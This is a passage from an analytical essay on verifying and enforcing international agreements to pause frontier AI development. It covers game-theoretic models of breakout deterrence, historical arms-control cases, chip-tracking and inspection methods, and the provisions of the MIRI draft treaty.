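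Gan bases the size of this effect on estimates from the AI Futures Project, which puts the American lead at four to eight months and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. For a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up, the simple formula implies that diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress. The full model, in which research accelerates, gives 81%. The simple formula gives 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured this share, so the 12 months that the rest of the example starts from are a judgement about China in 2026.

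### What it takes to deter a secret advance

In Gan's game, survival is worth 1 and control over the future another 4, which the two sides share equally unless one of them breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither side advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a side's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual compliance is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each side. By the same arithmetic, an open race is worth 1.0 to each, a successful breakout 3.2, and waiting while the rival breaks out 0.6. Without inspection this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both sides race.

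Inspection changes the calculation because inspectors may discover a breakout in time for the other side to restart its own programme. The cheat then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If *p* is the chance of discovery within the response window, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average, which is no better than compliance once *p* reaches 32%. With a 12-month window, inspectors must be able to uncover a running secret programme in no more than 31 months on average.

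A shorter window requires faster inspection. If *m* is the average number of findings per month and *w* the window in months, the chance of a timely discovery is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Deterrence then requires

*m* ≥ ξ / *w*, where ξ = ln[(breakout − race) / (compliance − race)] = ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383.

The two countries can sustain cooperation only if the inspection needed to deter a breakout costs each of them no more than it gains from the agreement. In the example, inspection that yields *m* findings a month is assumed to cost each country 27*m*, and each gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing. Neither will therefore accept more than 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556 findings a month. At that rate, deterring a breakout requires a window of at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

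Deterring a breakout is much easier than reliably stopping one. At a 32% chance of discovery, a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. The most intensive inspection both sides would accept gives only a 49% chance of timely discovery at the start of the pause. Raising that to 90% would take about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate they would accept. The agreement is therefore safe only if both governments weigh the outcomes as the example supposes. A leader who cheats after overestimating the gains or underestimating the inspectors will probably succeed.

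### Why the window shrinks during a pause

Even while everyone complies with a pause, the time available to detect and answer a later violation shrinks. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times as much research compute makes research twice as fast, so the speed of research at a given level of AI doubles every year. The gap in capability stays the same during the pause, but a secret programme that starts later has more chips.

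| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Value of compliance after paying for inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| **6** | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| **12** | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| **18** | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| **24** | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 18.9, the catch-up time falls to the critical 6.89 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but each country would rather race (worth 1.0) than pay for inspections. If the parties kept inspection at its original level to save money, the chance of a timely discovery would fall from 32% to 17% by month 24.

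A treaty with a fixed detection standard has the same weakness. A promise to find any violation within a year is good enough at the beginning, but a follower that starts to cheat at month 12 catches up in 8.61 months. Inspectors who find the programme after ten months would meet the standard but still be too late. Gan suggests a standard that tightens over time or an earlier scheduled restart.

Several changes to the example move the last date at which cooperation is supportable:

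| Change to the example | Cooperation supportable through month |
|---|---|
| **None** | 18.9 |
| **The leader needs one month to restart** | 14.8 |
| **The leader needs two months to restart** | 10.9 |
| **Compute doubles every three months** | 10.9 |
| **Verified, matched safety research** | 25.5 |
| **Inspection at half the cost** | 31.8 |
| **Inspection at twice the cost** | never |

At twice the cost, the critical window is 13.8 months, longer than the 12 months available on the first day. At half the cost, the limit is month 31.8 because the pause in the example lasts 36 months. After that point, the leader restarts on schedule before a cheater could catch up.

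Matched safety research means both countries do the same amount of safety work and let each other check it. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this lowers the risk of catastrophe from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about a third. Cutting the game's assumed 10% risk by the same proportion raises the value of compliance to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and inspection more valuable. Requiring matched research in the agreement would still be worthwhile if it made inspection up to 27% more expensive.

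The window shrinks only because compute grows. If the parties also stopped adding chips that could do forbidden work, the window would stay at its original length under the same equations. Gan treats compute growth as given, so the model leaves out this remedy, which may be the most direct one.

### Closer rivals have less time

The 12-month figure depends on the follower being weak. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, and learns nothing from the leader, catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring that follower takes about 2.7 times as much inspection, which is more than the two sides would pay for in Gan's example. If inspection cost half as much, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months and an agreement could begin, but under the model's formula it would last only about five months before the actual window became too short.

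If the two powers are also equal in capability, any secret progress immediately puts the one that cheats ahead. The time to detect and answer a violation then depends on how large a lead is decisive. If it takes a lead worth 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation can be sustained until month 12.4, but if six months are enough, it can never be sustained.

The last date also comes earlier when the stakes are unequal. If the leader would get 55% of the control in an open race, the follower gains less from an agreement that preserves this division and has more reason to attempt a breakout, so the last date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8. At 60%, it falls to month 2.9. A large lead may therefore give the follower less reason to comply, even though it gives the leader more time to respond. Gan does not connect the two effects, so the model does not show which is stronger.

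For Plan A, the case of equal rivals is more relevant than the main example, because the two powers would have raised their capability ceiling together for several years before the pause and would have had access to each other's AI. They would also pause at the top of Gan's index for five years, rather than at the bottom for three as in the main example.

### How much the dates depend on assumptions

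Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and changing the assumed danger changes the result considerably. In the simulation, an immediate race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of risk, a leader that discovers a violation would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of inspection deters the follower. Safety research during the pause makes a race more survivable, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation can be sustained from then until month 10.4. If full-speed development by one country carries a risk of 25% instead of 75%, the threat is credible from the first day, but cooperation is worth so little that it can be sustained only through month 0.1.

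Being overtaken also may not be a disaster for the leader. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the beginning while the leader waits out the full 36 months. The follower passes the frozen frontier but then has nothing left to copy, and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's speed. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top of the index first, in month 39.6. In this case, the time available to detect and answer the violation matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, such as for an attack.

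The model covers one review period at a time. In the model, a party that cheats cannot stop or hide its programme again, inspectors never raise false alarms, and the parties do not consider later renewals. Gan expects repeated renewals to make cooperation easier and false alarms to make it harder.

The size of the secret programme may matter more than any of this. In Gan's model, the cheat runs its entire normal research programme on a growing stock of chips. Under Plan A, it would have only the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed, and few or no new ones. Because research speed rises with the square root of compute, it would start at 12% to 17% of normal speed, depending on whether half or all of the hidden chips did research. By Gan's equations, it would need about eight to twelve years to make 12 months of normal-speed progress, which is close to the forecasters' estimate of more than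 a decade. If inspectors missed 15% of the chips, it would need about two and a half to four years.

The time available to detect and answer a violation could thus be months or years, depending mainly on how many chips inspectors can account for. A secret programme on the scale Gan assumes would be much easier to find than one that used 1.5% of a country's chips, but the model assumes that detection would have the same consequences for both.

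### Inspected chips and locked chips

Some agreements would only check how the parties use their chips, so a party could break out of the agreement immediately, but its rivals could respond just as quickly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) proposes combining limits on training compute with chip tracking and legal bans on dangerous research.

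Other agreements would build the rules into the chips, which would block forbidden work. In the version that Aarne and Petrie describe, a chip accepts new rules only if all or most member states have signed them cryptographically, so no government can exempt its own chips by decree. A government that wants to leave has to manufacture unrestricted chips, which takes time and gives the other members warning.

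A state whose chips are locked must unlock them before it can respond to a breakout. In Gan's example, each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months, and a delay of just over five months would rule out an agreement from the start. The locks also slow the cheating state. Cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months to its catch-up time at the start, so a lock with that effect is worthwhile if it delays the other side's response by less than 1.5 months.

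If a software flaw let one state unlock its own chips, that state could refuse to sign any change to the rules, which would keep every other state bound by them and prolong its advantage. Aarne and Petrie think some major states might reject locked chips for this reason alone. Even if no state cheats, blocs could use their signatures as leverage. If the rules on the chips expire unless a majority of three blocs renews them, two blocs can threaten to let them lapse unless the third meets their demands.

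If a state could win, or cause a catastrophe, by breaking the rules for a few hours, only a lock would work, because rivals would have no time to respond even if they noticed immediately. Aarne and Petrie do not find this plausible at present. They judge inspection to be the more stable design, but this assumes that inspection alone would address the dangers that led to the agreement. A mixed design may be more practical than either alone, because chips can't always detect whether a calculation is dangerous. The chips could block the most hazardous kinds of training, while developers share the results of safety tests on other powerful models.

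### Compute overhang

Growth in compute shortens the time available to respond to a violation. It also adds to the compute overhang, the chips that the parties could use for forbidden work if the restriction ended. The AI Futures Project compares this overhang to "dry tinder" that could cause a very fast takeoff once an agreement dissolved.

In Gan's model, compute is 16 times as large after a 24-month pause. A full-speed programme could then make in 6.5 months the progress that would have taken 18 months at the start of the pause. Governments would have about a third as long to notice that something was going wrong.

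The pause can still be worthwhile. In Gan's simulations, a year of safety research at the normal level cuts the danger at every later stage of development to 36% of what it would have been. A 24-month pause that both sides keep therefore lowers the overall risk of catastrophe from 80% to about 7%, even though development afterwards is much faster. The 7% figure applies only if the danger ends for everyone when the first country finishes. If the other country's programme remains dangerous until it finishes too, the pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 79%.

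Plan A would produce an especially large overhang because its economy runs on AI. Astral Codex Ten describes a payment to every citizen that is pegged to compute and grows from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. If the payment rises in proportion to compute, compute doubles about every four months, compared with every six months in Gan's example. Most of this compute would be in audited data centres, where its owners could not use it secretly, but a government that expelled the inspectors would have all the chips on its territory.

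The planners propose what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Each side would put its newest computers where the other could destroy them, so a government that left the agreement would risk losing the computers it planned to race with. Replacing training chips with inference-only chips would reduce the overhang without such a threat. Locks on the chips would also help for as long as they worked.

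### Automated research and the follower's catch-up time

AI that does AI research could help a follower catch up faster. Gan assumes that research becomes ten times as productive between the bottom and the top of the capability index. This has little effect on the response window in the main example, because the follower starts only slightly below the level where the leader stopped and its research is already about 87% as productive as the leader's would be. When Gan doubles the length of a full-speed takeoff from 18 to 36 months, the last supportable date moves only from month 18.9 to 19.1.

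Automation helps both countries, since the leader had equally good AI when it made the same progress. If a follower learns nothing from the leader, the time it needs to catch up therefore depends on how many months of full-speed progress it is behind and how its research capacity compares with the leader's.

In Gan's model, the follower works only at the productivity of its own AI, so the model probably overstates the window if the follower can do its research with a better AI system than any it could have built. The follower might steal such a system from the leader, and under Plan A it would have access to the leader's systems anyway. The tenfold increase and the one-year catch-up are assumptions, and Gan calls for measurements. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers' lag would roughly double if they could not follow American work. That supports a large role for copying but is not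 a test of automated research.

The AI Futures Project proposes to slow automated research directly by allowing companies to use only models above a certain age, such as nine months. If one country adopts such a rule while its rival races, the result may be worse than no rule. In Gan's simulations, a lag of this kind raises the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 87%, because the leader slows down most at the end, when its AI is most dangerous, and the follower nearly catches up. At one point the follower needs only 3.9 months to catch up.

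Better security lengthens the window. Halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time, while cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months. A leader could therefore make a pause easier to sustain by protecting its models and methods before the pause begins. Plan A, however, requires both sides to make their AI research public, which makes inspection easier but gives a cheat more to copy.

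### Small violations and missing chips

Most violations would probably fall far short of a breakout, and the parties may want to save the agreement. Gan's model doesn't allow for this, because a party that cheats cannot turn back and the only response to a discovered violation is to race. The model does show why forgiving even a small violation would leave the parties less time to detect and answer another. A follower that needed 12 months to catch up and has cheated for three needs only nine more, and it keeps what it learned even if it stops and apologises.

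Aarne and Petrie suggest more intrusive inspection as a remedy for lost trust. It would also compensate for the shorter window, but it would take away more of what each side gains from the agreement. Alternatively, the parties could let the leader advance far enough to restore the original gap. That would undo the cheater's advantage, but it would also advance the frontier that the pause was supposed to freeze.

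Missing chips are harder to deal with because there may be no violation at all. A government could move some of its chips to a secret data centre and report them lost, and inspectors might be unable to distinguish this from a real loss. Aarne and Petrie propose chips that work only with a cryptographic licence issued for each device. If the parties can verify that nobody renews the missing chips' licences, it no longer matters much whether the loss was honest.

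But whoever issues the licences can also switch off chips for political reasons. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so chips would stop working only if all of those states refused to license them. That safeguard conflicts with the use of licences against missing chips, because a government could license chips it had hidden. The parties would need a separate rule for chips reported missing, under which a single objection would keep them switched off.

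## What inspection requires states to reveal

Inspectors looking for a secret AI programme also see things that have nothing to do with cheating. A rival that visits a data centre learns where to aim an attack, and a check on a training run may expose the model. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this side effect is the main obstacle to limiting arms. They call it the transparency–security trade-off, because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without making the inspected state easier to defeat.

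### The least and the most that inspectors can see

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm in secret and another monitors it. In each round, secret work costs *k* and has a small chance λ of producing new weapons. The inspected state decides whether to let inspectors in, and the access it gives them determines τ, the chance per round that they detect secret work.

The inspected state must do better by complying than by cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement:

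δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

N is what new weapons would be worth to the inspected state, P is what that state gets if the monitor catches and punishes it, and δ is the discount factor, slightly below 1. S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, so it is the most the monitor can offer as a reward for compliance. A state that cheats loses that reward if the weapons succeed and become known, or if inspectors find the work earlier. This condition sets a minimum value for τ.

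The security requirement sets a ceiling:

1 + δM(τ) + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

M(τ) is what the monitor could get by attacking or racing while the other state is open to inspection, and it grows as inspectors see more. C is what the inspected state gets without a deal. The right-hand side is the total available for the two states to divide, at 1 per round. A deal must give the monitor at least M(τ), and the inspected state at least what it could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. If these minimums add up to more than the total, one side will break the deal.

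Suppose δ is 0.99, so there are 100 units to divide. Secret work uses up 0.5 units and has a 5% chance of success per round, and new weapons would be worth 90 units to the inspected state. In a conflict without inspections, the monitor would get 53 units, the inspected state would get 42, and 5 would be lost. If inspections gave the monitor no advantage in a conflict, τ would have to be at least 35%.

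Suppose perfect monitoring would shift 5 units from the inspected state to the monitor in a conflict, and partial monitoring would shift a proportional share. The floor for sufficient access is then 37% and the ceiling for safe access is 62%, so any level in between supports a deal. If perfect monitoring would shift 10 units, the floor rises to 39% and the ceiling falls to 31%. No level of access is then both sufficient and safe, so the two states end up in a conflict that wastes 5 units they could have shared.

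Coe and Vaynman find that a deal is always possible if inspectors learn only whether the other side is cheating, however tempting it is to cheat and however slow the response would be. With perfect monitoring, the monitoring state would see a breakout as soon as it began and would be no worse off than without a deal. This directly challenges Aschenbrenner's claim that easy breakout makes any AI treaty unstable. But Coe and Vaynman assume that arming only uses up resources. AI also creates wealth, so a government may believe that a race would leave more to divide than a restriction would.

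The trade-off is mildest when inspectors have few places to visit and those places hold few other secrets. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, because spies could easily see a battleship under construction. They never agreed on limits for armies or air forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because it did not want others to find out that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. A country that trails in AI could object for the same reason, since inspectors would learn how far behind it is.

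### The INF Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but intermediate-range missiles were smaller and sat on mobile launchers that could move at night, so each side needed inspectors on the other's territory. As Coe and Vaynman recount, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept such inspections either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes.

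From 1986, American negotiators sought less intrusive inspections. They proposed access to only one missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. They knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Soviet leaders decided that their military's objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting its strength. In the model's terms, better design reduced the exposure from each inspection, and Soviet leaders lowered their estimate of how much exposure mattered.

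Jane Vaynman puts more weight on politics in a 2026 book. She argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary, *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. The INF Treaty did not last despite its well-designed inspections, which ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

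The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. Under Article VI, a state that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three depositary governments, secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. Part of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise.

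In 1979, anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign governments had no right to inspect the site and settle the question. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible. The United States had already given up its own offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, so it risked little by signing a ban on such weapons that it could not verify. A country that valued its frontier AI programme would have much more to lose from a similar ban.

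Two cases cannot show how much inspection matters by itself, since missiles are easier to count than microbes. AI shares features with both. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to trace than a culture of bacteria. But unlike a banned missile, which is a violation wherever it is, a chip can be used legally one hour and illegally the next, much as the same fermenter can make vaccines or weapons. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) describes the dilemma this creates for states that want to restrain military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses.

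Leaks would also be more damaging than they were under the INF Treaty. A Soviet inspector who learned how an American missile worked still needed a factory to build one, but someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only chips to run it. Copying also makes disarmament hard to prove, because a government can delete a model in front of inspectors and keep another copy.

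Near superintelligence, an AI restriction might also need much closer monitoring than the INF Treaty did. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the minimum monitoring an agreement needs rises with the gain from cheating, and Aschenbrenner's comparison with near-total nuclear disarmament suggests that this gain would be very large for AI. INF inspectors could miss a few missiles without serious consequences, but AI inspectors would need to catch every hidden training run if a single one could be decisive.

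### What AI inspectors would check

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper that has not been through formal peer review, Baker, Kulp and colleagues study how states could check rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. Each party would declare its large data centres and what it does with them. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

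- The declared work really took place as described.
- That work followed the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- No large stock of chips exists outside the declared data centres.

A state that cheats will use the method inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors catch 95% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centres, their chance of catching a careful cheat is about 20%.

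Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four points. One uses security features inside the AI chips. Two use separate devices: taps that record data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Cheating is harder when several layers work at once, partly because anyone who tampers with chips or sensors needs accomplices who might talk.

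| What inspectors check | How | What they may learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip production and stocks** | Follow chips from the factory to their owners, and tear down samples | Customers, output and chip designs | Visits could start now, but older chips are hard to trace |
| **Declared data centres** | Count chips and install cameras | Locations, layout and capacity, which would help an attacker | Could start now |
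| **The work chips perform** | Check chip records, network traffic or power use, and rerun samples of the work | Model weights, training data and algorithms | Needs years of research |
| **Staff** | Interview employees and protect whistleblowers | Trade secrets and anything else employees know | Could start now, but reliability is unknown |
| **Hidden sites** | Use satellites, intelligence, supplier records and visits to suspect sites | Military and other secrets unrelated to AI | Partly ready, with serious gaps |

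The checks that could start now are good at finding chips but reveal little about how they are used. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart judge that inspectors could begin visiting data centres at once, but that the vast majority of the methods they review need years of development. They assume that a well-resourced state is trying to defeat the system. They prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because a developer can spread one training run over many small sites.

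Inspectors could check the work itself by repeating a randomly chosen part of a training run, using the starting point, data and code that the developer declares, and comparing the results. A match shows that the declared work could have produced the model, but a developer might invent a plausible record of work it never did. Inspectors therefore also need to test for forged records and confirm that the declared work accounts for all of the chips' time. If that accounting had a 5% margin of error, a country with 4 million chips could hide the full-time work of 200,000 of them.

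Scher and Thiergart note that greater physical access can often substitute for missing technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* makes a stronger claim: if inspectors could question employees, examine equipment and see digital records, an unapproved training run would be about as hard to hide as an aeroplane taking off in front of an air-traffic controller. The comparison suits known data centres better than hidden ones, since a controller already knows where the runways are. Such broad access is also the kind the inspected state is most likely to consider unsafe, so it may make detection likely enough only by revealing more than the state will tolerate.

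Staff are a promising source of information because frontier development involves many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But a state could limit a violation to a small, loyal group, and automation may reduce the number of people it needs. Past revelations also came slowly. Vladimir Pasechnik, who told Britain about the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected in 1989, 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Both disclosures would have come too late for an agreement with a 12-month response window.

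### Testing a sample of chips

To check whether anyone has secretly altered the security features of AI chips, inspectors can strip a chip layer by layer, scan each layer with an electron microscope and compare the result with the approved design. This destroys the chip and reveals its design, so they would test only a random sample.

If inspectors test one chip in 1,000, any particular altered chip has a 99.9% chance of going untested. The chance that all the chips in a batch of 1,000 altered chips go untested is 0.999^1000, or 37%, so the inspectors have a 63% chance of catching at least one. The table shows the cost of higher assurance for a stock of 4 million chips at $30,000 each, the figures Baker and colleagues use to illustrate the cost of replacing insecure chips. It includes only the cost of the destroyed chips, not laboratories or staff.

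| Chance of catching a batch of 1,000 | Chips tested per 1,000 | Chips destroyed | Value of destroyed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| **63%** | 1.0 | 4,000 | $120 million |
| **95%** | 3.0 | 12,000 | $360 million |
| **99%** | 4.6 | 18,400 | $550 million |

Large violations are much easier to catch than small ones. Testing one chip in 1,000 would have a 99.3% chance of catching a batch of 5,000 altered chips. To have a 95% chance of catching a batch of 100, inspectors would have to destroy about 118,000 chips, worth $3.5 billion. Sampling therefore suits an agreement that covers only projects with thousands of chips, the scale that Baker and colleagues have in mind.

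These figures assume that the test catches every alteration and that inspectors can sample from the whole stock. Chips that a government has kept off the register will never be in the sample, however many registered chips inspectors destroy.

### False alarms and refusals

More testing also produces more false alarms. If the laboratory wrongly flags one in 1,000 good chips, the 4,000 tests in the cheapest option produce about four false alarms, and the 12,000 needed for 95% assurance about twelve. Inspectors can repeat the scans, but each unexplained result gives suspicious officials an argument for leaving the agreement.

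Suppose A is 90% sure that B is keeping a pause. A yearly inspection flags 90% of cheaters and 5% of honest parties. After one alarm, A's confidence that B is complying falls to 33%. That is enough for A to keep the pause in the stag hunt described earlier, where it needed 11%, but not in the version with a larger prize, where it needed 50%. An honest party inspected every year would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm within ten years.

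Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their main model. They say a modest rate would not change the results much, but that a deal becomes harder to sustain as the rate rises, because a state may be punished even if it complies. Complying then benefits the state less, so the monitor has to offer it more.

When a result is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation and then, if necessary, escalate to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of the data centre. An honest party can clear its name this way, but each stage may expose more, and it may eventually prefer to refuse than to reveal anything further.

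Iraq shows how dangerous it can be for a state to refuse inspections. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that protected him. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to fear, which they consider reasonable because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to organise Saddam's overthrow. Senior American officials took the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

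An AI agreement would face the same ambiguity. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Without such a rule, a state could hide a violation by refusing access, but the rule also makes a state that is protecting an unrelated military secret look guilty. The parties could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance which rooms and records inspectors may see, and what a state must offer instead when it withholds access.

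A neutral inspectorate could also help if it told the other parties only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and keep out spies, and the Iraqi inspections failed to keep them out. The inspectorate would lack a major power's intelligence services, which may be the best means of finding hidden sites.

### Proving a claim without exposing the secret

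AI inspectors may eventually have something like the INF sensor, which revealed one fact about a missile and kept the rest of its design secret. Some existing chips have a security feature called Confidential Computing, which lets two parties agree on a test program and give their encrypted data only to that program. The hardware is supposed to run the program as written and sign the result. A developer could then prove that its model had passed a safety test without showing the model to the inspectors.

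The result of an inspection can be a simple pass or fail, which is one bit of information. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits, so even thousands of such results would not let a rival reconstruct it. The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and the software group OpenMined, according to Baker and colleagues, but those partners were cooperating, and a hostile government would be a harder test.

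If the inspectors and the developer don't trust each other's chips, they could share control of a small computing centre. The inspectors would supply and operate the machines so that the developer could not falsify the tests. To keep the inspectors from taking the model, the developer would guard the building and limit what left it.

Scher and Thiergart also favour a method that needs no access to code. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group but very slow ones between groups. The chips could still run existing models and send text to users, but could not efficiently exchange the data needed for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology. The method would still require physical access and monitoring, and it would also prevent permitted large training runs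 in the same data centre.

The record of hardware security gives reason to doubt the more ambitious tools. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's report that 55 vulnerabilities came to light in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. Chipmakers also put performance first when designing AI chips, and inspectors may distrust the company that designed them. An American inspector would have to rely on security features in Huawei's chips, and a Chinese inspector on those in Nvidia's. A software update may not fix a flaw built into the hardware, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

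Separate devices avoid some of these problems, since both sides can help design them and fit them to existing chips. But a tap on a connection carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only a sample or would have to analyse the data immediately. Inspectors also do not yet have a complete way to prove from such data that a cluster did only its declared work. Power sensors reveal less but are less precise.

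In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version of a secure processor for monitoring existing chips in less than two years. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed basic problems in both the hardware and the analysis. They outline a plausible solution to each problem, but nobody has shown that these solutions would withstand an attack by a major state.

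If models are as easy to steal as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe, it matters less how mature these tools are, because an inspector might reveal little beyond what a rival's spies could obtain anyway. A leader that secured its models before a pause would gain time to respond to cheating, but would also have more to lose by letting inspectors in.

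## How strict limits affect who joins and who complies

Inspectors can show that a state is keeping an agreement, but not that the agreement has changed what the state does. Governments keep most of their treaties, but in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned that this may only show how little most treaties require. They focused on an agreement's depth, meaning how far it makes a party depart from what it would have done otherwise. Two states that promise to build no more missiles than they had already planned can comply fully without changing their plans.

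### Why deeper agreements need more enforcement

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that deeper agreements usually raise the gain from cheating as well as the gain from cooperating. Suppose two rivals each cut back dangerous AI work by an amount *d*. Each gains 3*d* a year from the other's restraint, because it makes the world safer. Each also loses *d*² a year from its own restraint. This loss grows faster than the cuts because each side gives up its least useful work first. A side that secretly cheats avoids the loss and still benefits from the other's restraint, until the other finds out and the agreement ends.

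| Depth (*d*) | Yearly gain from the agreement | Extra yearly gain from cheating | Years without the agreement needed to deter one year of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| **1** | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| **1.5** | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.0 |

Increasing the depth from 1 to 1.5 adds only an eighth to what each side gains but doubles the punishment needed. If a single violation could be decisive, as Aschenbrenner fears, there might be no later years in which to punish anyone.

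Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments rarely sign treaties they intend to break. They attributed most violations to ambiguous wording, governments' lack of means to do what they promised, and the time it takes to change an economy or a bureaucracy. If so, clearer rules, technical help and patient negotiation would do more good than sanctions, which governments seldom use. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that the record of good compliance comes largely from treaties that gave governments little reason to cheat.

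Some governments would probably violate an AI agreement because they are unable to comply, and others would do so deliberately. A ministry that cannot find every small cluster of chips on its territory needs help. If a government is hiding a training run, it has to be given a reason to stop. Other governments may be unable to tell for some time which kind of violation they are dealing with.

Strong enforcement also makes a deal harder to reach, because states expect the deal to last. James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) shows that the longer states expect to live with a deal, the more they gain by holding out for better terms. Suppose better terms are worth 1 a year to the side that gets them, and each side loses 3 for every year without a deal. If the deal would last two years, better terms are worth 2, so neither side would wait even a year for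 them. If it would last 20 years, they are worth 20, so a side could hold out for six years, losing 18, and still come out ahead if the other then gave way. Both sides may hold out at once, and they would keep racing to develop AI in the meantime.

The economist Scott Barrett pointed out in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that a state can avoid any penalty for cheating by never joining an agreement, or by leaving it. Negotiators may therefore have to choose between a strict agreement among a few states and a weak one among many. A strict agreement among a few is of limited use for AI, because outsiders keep advancing. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If only the United States and China paused, they expect the next developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

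### What the MIRI draft requires

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft agreement that Scher and colleagues wrote for it. The draft is about as strict as an AI agreement could be without requiring AI chips to be destroyed.

The draft prohibits new training runs above 10^24 operations, and further training of existing models above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no approval. Developers were already training models above these limits. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models were above the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but training a new one on that scale would require a special exemption.

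Each member would have 120 days to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares the threshold to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Private owners could keep their chips. Monitors would track new chips from the factory, and the members' governing council could cap yearly production. A cap would slow the growth in compute, and in Gan's model that growth shortens the response window.

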